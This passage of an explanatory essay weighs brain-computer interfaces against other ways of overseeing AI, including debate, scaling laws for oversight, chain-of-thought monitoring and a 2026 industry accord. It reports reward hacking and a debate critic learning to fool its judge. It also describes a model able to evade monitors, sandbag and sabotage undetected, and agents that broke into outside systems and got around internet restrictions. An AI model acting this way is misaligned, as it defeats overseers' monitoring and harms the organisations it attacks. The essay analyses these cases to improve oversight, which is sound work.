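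The largest of these models had 864 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* suggests that a lack of data may explain the result and recommends recording each person for at least tens of hours. More data might well help a model predict moral judgements, but a model that predicts them accurately may still act against them.

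Brain data has been more useful for hearing and seeing. The roadmap describes how Moussa and colleagues trained speech models on brain scans of people listening to stories. The models got better at recognising speech and classifying sentences. McCay (2026), a researcher at the University of Sydney, cites an experiment in which brain waves recorded from the scalp improved a language model by changing how much weight it gave to each part of a text. The gains in both experiments were in performance rather than safety.

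Dapello and colleagues (2022) came closer to a safety benefit. They trained image-recognition models on recordings from monkeys' brains, and the models became harder to fool with slightly altered pictures. This would be useful in a self-driving car or a security scanner, but it has no obvious effect on an AI's goals. Lindsey and colleagues (2023) also made models harder to fool, using cheaper data. They had people click on the important parts of images and trained the models to focus there.

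### Borrowing safer designs from the brain

Neuroscience could help make AI safe even if developers never train an AI on brain activity. Slightly altered pictures still fool AI despite bigger datasets and more computing power, according to *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an essay in The Transmitter by one of the roadmap's co-authors. Human vision copes with such changes easily, so researchers could study how the brain does it and build the same protection into AI.

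The roadmap also proposes working out the brain's loss functions. A loss function is a formula that scores how badly a system is doing, and training adjusts the system to lower the score. Hunger works a little like this, because food becomes less rewarding as a person fills up. If an AI gets one point for every paper clip it makes, it always has a reason to make more. If the first clip earns one point and each later clip earns half as much as the one before, the total can never exceed two points, and after a few dozen clips the AI has almost nothing left to gain. That removes one reason to turn the world into paper clips, although the AI might still do harm to secure its points.

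Copying the whole brain would also copy its faults, such as the tendency to fight wars and favour one's own group. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* therefore recommends copying useful features, such as cooperation and robust perception, and leaving out harmful ones, such as aggression. But nobody understands the most useful features well enough to copy them. AI is also not becoming more brain-like by itself. The paper reports that scores for how closely image models match the brain's visual system have barely changed in six years.

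Milan Cvitkovic, who argues that neurotechnology is critical for AI alignment, says researchers need a precise account of deception to find out whether an AI is deceiving people as a human would. He thinks the best way to check that account is to test it in people, which he sees as another reason to study the brain.

However, developers may not need a definition of deception based on human lying. They could define deception by its effects, as repeatedly causing false beliefs for some purpose other than the truth. This would cover a chatbot that gives false answers because it is playing a character, which the human-based definition might miss. Defining deception by its effects works well if developers can observe the bad behaviour, but less well if an AI behaves well only during testing, because developers would then need to recognise deception from what happens inside the system.

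### The same knowledge could make AI more powerful

Neuroscience has long helped make AI more capable. It inspired artificial neurons, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards), and the layered networks that first made image recognition work well. A discovery about how the brain learns from few examples could make AI safer in unfamiliar situations, but it would also make AI cheaper to train.

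McCay and his colleagues call one version of this risk the "neural democratisation of AI". Better neurotechnology produces more data, which helps scientists build better models of the brain. AI developers use these models to design systems that need less data and energy. More companies and countries can then build the most advanced AI, so governments have more developers to regulate. This is a hypothesis. Today's leading systems became powerful without detailed models of the brain, but each step is plausible.

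The roadmap favors projects that improve safety without greatly increasing capability. This is sensible, but researchers often cannot tell in advance whether a project will meet that standard. Using neuroscientists' methods to examine existing AI systems is probably safer than copying the brain's learning rules, because it first produces an explanation rather than a new kind of AI.

niplav treats this kind of work, called interpretability, as the standard that other safety research has to beat, and doubts that BCIs meet it. Reviewing the arguments did raise niplav's estimate of the value of BCI research for alignment, by a factor of about 1.5, but not enough to change that conclusion.

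### Smarter safety researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares favour enhancing people to solve alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its developers intend, rather than to keep pace with AI. Keeping pace would require people to improve for as long as AI did, whereas a small group would have to find a reliable alignment method only once, and everyone else could then use it.

Yudkowsky has been asked how enhanced researchers would find that method. He has in effect replied that they would have to work it out themselves, and that if they need his help they are not enhanced enough. His reply is consistent, but it doesn't give anyone a way to judge how much enhancement would be enough. The plan also depends on the proposed halt, because without it AI could become dangerous before the enhanced researchers were ready.

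BCIs are not the most promising way to produce such researchers. Shulman notes that much of the variation in people's cognitive abilities comes from early brain development, including genes active at that stage. Adults would receive an implant after that development has finished, so he expects large gains to be "tricky". A commenter on *Distillation of neurotech and alignment workshop* estimates that most of the interesting uses would need perhaps more than a million precise connections. Electrodes are probably decades away from recording that many neurons at once, and enhancement would probably require writing to them too.

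Genetic methods work on the brain as it develops, but they are also slow. If parents chose or edited embryos for higher intelligence in 2027, the children would turn 25 in 2052, about when they might start work as researchers. That is still sooner than electrodes would reach a million neurons at past rates of growth. Many people object to altering children in this way. BCIs could help researchers who are already trained, so they might produce a small gain sooner, though no study has shown even a small gain in healthy people.

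Running a copy of a researcher's mind on a computer could produce faster thinkers with human values. Shulman warns that scientists would probably understand parts of the brain, such as the circuits of the cortex, before they could copy a particular person. AI developers could use that partial knowledge to build human-level AI first.

One commenter on *Biological superintelligence* doubts that good BCIs, mind copying or genetic enhancement will arrive before human-level AI. The commenter is probably right if development continues at its current pace.

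### Checking whether leaders are sincere

Shulman also suggests a use for neurotechnology that requires no enhancement. If the United States and China agreed not to build human-level AI, each side would worry that the other was cheating. Leaders could let a device check whether they were lying when they denied having a secret project. This might make an agreement possible between governments that do not trust each other.

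Current decoders cannot support this. They can pick up words or the general meaning of a story, but not whether the person believes what they are saying. A leader with something to hide could also think about other things, which was enough to defeat the functional MRI decoders. And few leaders would agree to brain surgery or to being scanned by a machine that a rival had programmed.

Even a much better test could lead to false accusations. Suppose it correctly identifies 90% of liars and 90% of honest people, and ten in every hundred leaders are lying. It would flag nine of the ten liars but also nine of the 90 honest leaders. Half of the leaders it flagged would therefore be honest, and falsely accusing just one of them might end a treaty.

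A leader can also be sincere and wrong. Officials could hide a project from the president so that the president would pass the test, and a leader who means to keep a promise today may change their mind next year. Inspectors would still have to check laboratories and data centres.

A reliable test would also be dangerous if misused. A government could use it on its own staff, journalists or political opponents, who might have no right to refuse. *Don’t build mindreading* opposes developing the technology at all. One reader replies that researchers could first work out the safeguards, such as software designed for security from the start, and improve the hardware only once that was safe.

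## How people could keep oversight of AI without merging

People often oversee others who know far more than they do. For example, a hospital board can suspend a surgeon even if none of its members can operate. The merging argument's second premise is that people who fall far behind AI will lose control. Critics of this premise think people could oversee AI much as they oversee human experts. Methods for doing this have had some success in experiments but are not yet reliable, and AI systems got past their developers' safeguards several times in 2026. A brain link would probably not have prevented those failures.

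### What an overseer needs

Oversight takes reliable information, sound judgement and the power to stop a system. None of these requires people to be as intelligent as the system. For example, a hospital board may not know how to repair a heart valve, but it can see that one surgeon's patients die twice as often as expected. It can then halt that surgeon's operations while an outside surgeon reviews the cases.

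The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on losing control of AI similarly argues that policymakers don't need to know the technical details, but they have to ask for the critical information and know when to step in. The institute proposes five levels of severity to help them decide.

A board that oversees surgeons can hire a reviewer as skilled as they are, but no person would be as capable as a superintelligence. The reviewer would have to be another AI, which people would also need a reason to trust. Surgeons also work at human speed, so a board that acts within days can prevent most of the harm, whereas thousands of copies of an AI could do a great deal of damage in an hour.

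People could also rely on experts to check AI, much as shareholders rely on auditors to check a large company's accounts and on the law to punish fraud. Most shareholders could not check the accounts themselves. This arrangement works only if the auditors are competent and independent. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, which also earned large consulting fees from the company, approved misleading accounts. Faster brains would not have helped the shareholders, because the information they received was wrong. A large AI model is also harder to audit than a company's accounts, which are kept in a form that auditors can follow, because nobody can fully trace how the model reaches a decision.

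These comparisons are good evidence that people can control experts who know more than they do, but weaker evidence that people could control an AI that surpasses every available expert.

People would also have to choose what to check, since anyone who tried to review everything would become the bottleneck described earlier. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that automatic checks handle most changes AI agents make to software, while people make the final call on any that alter an important decision. If agents make 10,000 changes a week and 20 of them alter an important decision, one person could spend two hours on each of those 20. The weak point is the sorting, because a harmful change that looks routine would never reach that person.

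### Russell's case for AI that is unsure what people want

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that if people need brain surgery just to survive a technology they built, they have probably made a mistake earlier.

Russell thinks the mistake is giving machines a fixed objective. According to Freethink's *How to stop runaway AI*, he expects a machine that pursues one to cause catastrophes nobody intended, because it cannot foresee all the consequences of its actions. He would instead build AI that tries to satisfy human preferences, starts out uncertain what they are, and learns about them from what people do.

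This uncertainty would give the AI a reason to accept correction. As an invented example, suppose an AI thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its user and a 40% chance of costing the user 10 points. It has three options:

- **Act without asking:** 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average.
- **Do nothing:** 0 points.
- **Ask the user, who will stop the plan if it is bad:** 0.6 × 10 = 6 points on average.

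The AI does best by asking, so it has no reason to disable the user's veto, as niplav feared a misaligned AI would.

But the result depends on the user's judgement. If the user gives the wrong answer 40% of the time, asking is worth only 2 points, the same as acting alone. An AI that is certain the plan is good also gains nothing by asking. Developers would therefore have to keep the AI uncertain for as long as it might be wrong. They would also have to teach it to work out what people want when their behaviour is a poor guide, as with a smoker who wishes they could quit.

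Russell's proposal is a good answer to the claim that people have to merge with AI, but it describes a goal for developers more than a finished method. Air Mail's *The View from Here* reports that he has called for a change of approach since the 1990s and that few people listened.

### Control without superhuman minds

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that people will face the kind of superintelligence that supporters of merging fear. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because businesses adopt technology much more slowly than researchers improve it.

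Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power. People are powerful mainly because they use tools, and AI is another tool that can add to their power. They describe AI as something "we can and should remain in control of" (quoted on the blog irvingwb, 2025), and they expect controlling it to make up a growing share of human work.

*AI as Normal Technology* argues against having a person approve every action. That would remove most of the benefit of automation, so people would either approve everything without looking or lose business to a less careful competitor. A summary of the paper lists the controls it recommends instead, including audits, monitoring, fail-safes and circuit breakers that halt a system when something unusual happens. Another is "least privilege", or giving a system only the access its task requires. For example, an AI that answers customers' questions about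 deliveries would be able to see their orders but not issue refunds. The company can enforce that limit without understanding how the AI thinks.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens calls the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong". She also argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, it doesn't follow that AI is like earlier technologies. This objection is sound, because a technology can spread slowly and still be unlike anything before it. Some AI agents, unlike power stations, have looked for ways around their safety systems.

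Narayanan and Kapoor are most convincing about the AI systems companies use today, which people can restrict in many ordinary ways. Their forecast covers only the foreseeable future, and they divide work between people and AI on the assumption that superintelligence does not arrive. Someone who expects superintelligence needs additional methods of oversight.

### How debate could help a weaker judge

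Scalable oversight means methods that let people judge AI work they could not judge unaided, usually with help from other AI systems. One of the best-studied is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed while at OpenAI. It works like this:

1. Two AI systems receive a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements that defend their own answer or attack the other's.
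3. A judge reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
4. During training, the system that wins earns a reward at the other's expense, so both learn to make winning arguments.

The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, telling the truth is the best way to win.

Counting prime numbers shows how a judge can settle a question that would take far too long to answer directly. Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 1,000, and the judge has time to check only one number. The right answer is 168, but an AI called Alice says 169. She must split her total, and claims 95 primes up to 500 and 74 from 501 to 1,000. Her opponent, Bob, says the second figure is wrong. Alice must then split that range, and Bob again picks the false half. After about ten rounds they reach a single number, such as 667, which Alice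 has to claim is prime. The judge finds that 667 is 23 × 29, and Alice loses. If she had said 168, Bob would have had no false claim to attack.

Doubling the range adds only one round. A debate about the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ would take about 100 rounds, although a computer checking a billion numbers per second would need far longer than the age of the universe to cover that range.

Irving and colleagues give a general version of this result, which uses two terms from computer science. A task takes **polynomial time** if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question, such as its square. If the steps grow as the square, doubling the size of the question multiplies the work by about four. **PSPACE** is the set of questions a computer can settle with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size, however long it takes. One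 example is working out perfect play in Go when the number of turns is limited.

A theorem about debate between AIs suggests that an opponent who points out errors greatly extends what a judge can decide. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a judge, limited to polynomial time, who will reach the right verdict if both debaters play optimally. Without an opponent, a judge with the same limit can settle only questions whose answers come with evidence that is quick to check, such as a completed sudoku.

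Optimal play is a demanding condition because neither debater can ever miss a flaw. The theorem also gives the debaters unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, not a forecast of what AI will do. Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates that the honest side can win with limited computing power. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge needs to inspect very few points, a number that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

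Everyday questions are rarely as easy to divide into parts as a list of numbers. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about where to go on holiday, in which Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can check how long the express service takes, but the debate leads to a good holiday only if the decision really depends on the passport.

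### Tests with people and weaker AI judges

People seem to judge better after reading a debate, but the gain is small. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half began with a false belief about the subject. In the main test, participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% in another group, who questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer.

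The debate result of 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% people would have scored by guessing the second time. Judging from the percentages, only about 92 people took the main test, which is too few to show a clear difference. Combining several people's votes, with more weight for confident ones, worked better and raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate in groups added nothing.

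More confident participants were more likely to be right. Only about a quarter of participants were at least 85% sure after a debate, but 75% of that group chose correctly. An overseer could accept confident verdicts and send the rest for further checks.

The results for AI judges were mixed. When Carro and colleagues gave the models no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. These results matter because people cannot judge every answer during training, so AI would have to judge many of them.

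*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain part of the inconsistency. The researchers tested five pairs of a stronger AI and a weaker judge on programming and logic problems, and debate helped in three. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The share of wrong answers the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. One critique worked as well as a longer exchange, so the method would need less computation. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but developers could test for both conditions before relying on debate.

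The most useful test so far comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). Reward hacking is when an AI learns to impress its judge without doing the task properly. The researchers trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI as the judge. Without debate, the judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. With debate, in which a critic pointed out errors, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed high for much longer. A model trained with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

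However, the critic also learned to fool the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, until the researchers set a length limit. They think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless someone restricts the debaters. The limit solved the problem here, but it also stopped the critic from fully explaining complicated errors.

AI systems may be easier to oversee if they cooperate instead of competing. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which AI systems work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can check. The method raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average. This makes sense because the judge needs to know exactly where two answers differ, and the more persuasive debater may not make that clear.

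### How large a gap can overseers handle?

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues measured how well oversight works as the gap in ability between overseer and overseen grows. They had AI models play four games in which one side tried to escape oversight and the other tried to prevent it. They rated the models with Elo, the system used to rank chess players. A chess player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should score about 91% of the points in their games.

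From the results, Engels and colleagues estimated how often people could expect oversight to succeed against a system 400 points above the first trusted overseer in general ability:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which side is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
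| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The debate figure looks best, but a judge could score 50% by tossing a coin, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. These are poor odds for anything dangerous, and they get worse as the gap between the overseer and the AI widens.

The estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which people trust one AI to help check a slightly stronger one, which then helps check the next. This keeps each gap in ability small, but every step has to succeed. If each of five steps has a 95% chance of succeeding, the chance that all five succeed is 77%. At 99% per step, it is 95%.

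The numbers are not reliable forecasts, because the models were playing roles, the hidden faults were often obvious to people, and the simulated escapes involved no real computer systems. The more lasting finding is that some tasks favour the overseer. In one set of debates, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judges. Developers could look for forms of oversight that give the overseer this advantage.

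The best argument for enhancement here is that if a large gap in ability is the problem, making people more capable would narrow it. But as niplav argued, AI would soon outgrow a one-off gain in human ability. AI overseers can instead improve along with the systems they check, provided people have good reason to trust them.

### Looking inside the model

In debate, people judge an AI by its arguments. Interpretability researchers instead look at the activity inside a model and try to work out what it represents, such as a person, a mistake or an intention to mislead. If this worked reliably, an overseer could tell that a model was hiding something even when its answers looked perfect. So far, researchers can explain only parts of what a large model does.

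People can also read the model's reasoning, which takes fewer resources. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, which may be another AI, can search these steps for signs of trouble. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called this check valuable but "fragile".

The check has since weakened. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's written reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary text.

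Forkast reports that a measure of how well a model can control its written reasoning rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. This control makes a model harder to monitor, because it is better able to leave out whatever a monitor is looking for.

OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. The fall in monitorability makes these good results harder to trust, because a model that can hide its reasoning may also behave well only when it expects a test. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning.

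Part of the concern is Astra's design. Fortune (2026) reports that it uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same parts of the model repeatedly, so more of the reasoning can happen before the model produces any text. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI's effects, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

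A brain link could deliver a model's written reasoning to a person faster, but it could not supply any reasoning the model had left out.

### Outside evaluators, laws and a slower pace

Companies have reasons to play down problems with their own products, so good oversight also depends on outsiders. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and supervision by company boards. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. According to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026), the White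 House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

It is too early to say whether the accord works, because most of the deadlines the companies had agreed to were still to come in early December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and each aims to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

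Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the Enron case shows why the question matters. Auditors may hesitate to give bad news to a company that chooses and pays them, and nobody can punish a company for ignoring a voluntary accord.

Legal duties are harder to ignore than voluntary commitments. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) cites the law as one sign that lawmakers are paying more attention to loss of control. Incident reports give officials information, but they usually arrive after something has gone wrong.

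Slowing development would give all these methods time to improve. In The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), Soares describes alignment as an engineering problem that people can solve with enough time, and calls for a global agreement to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

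*US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that Musk also backed Amodei's call, while Trump supported continued development and said the United States could not let China take the lead. Musk's and Altman's support is striking because both have argued for merging on the grounds that AI's progress is so hard to stop. But a slowdown fails if any competitor carries on, as McConaghy warned, and in December there was no international agreement to prevent that.

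### Would a brain link have prevented the failures of 2026?

Several failures in 2026 show that oversight still needs to improve a lot. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In September, an agent that OpenAI was training got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported.

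People didn't need greater intelligence to see that the agents' actions were unacceptable. The tests and training should have kept the agents away from outside systems, but an engineer with an implant could have configured a test just as badly. Better monitoring might have caught the agents sooner, since OpenAI did not conclude that they had probably attacked Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

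Faster reading would have helped people very little in overseeing the agents in the Hugging Face case. METR found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If each contained 50 words, a person reading 240 words a minute would need about 243 hours to read them all. A brain-computer link that doubled the person's reading speed would still leave more than 120 hours of reading. An AI monitor could search the same material much faster and alert a person to the worst of it.

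People did stop some of the danger without matching the AI's abilities. OpenAI halted the affected training run in September. Reuters reported that the company also shelved the planned release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. In both cases, people had enough information and power to act. But the decisions were up to the company, and a less cautious developer might have carried on.

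Future failures may be harder to recognise. An AI could propose a drug, a financial system or a design for its own successor whose dangers no person understands, even with all the relevant information. An enhancement that improved people's understanding could help if it left their judgement independent, but a faster connection alone would not. Debate and interpretability are meant for these cases, but nobody has shown that they work when an AI is far more capable than its overseers.
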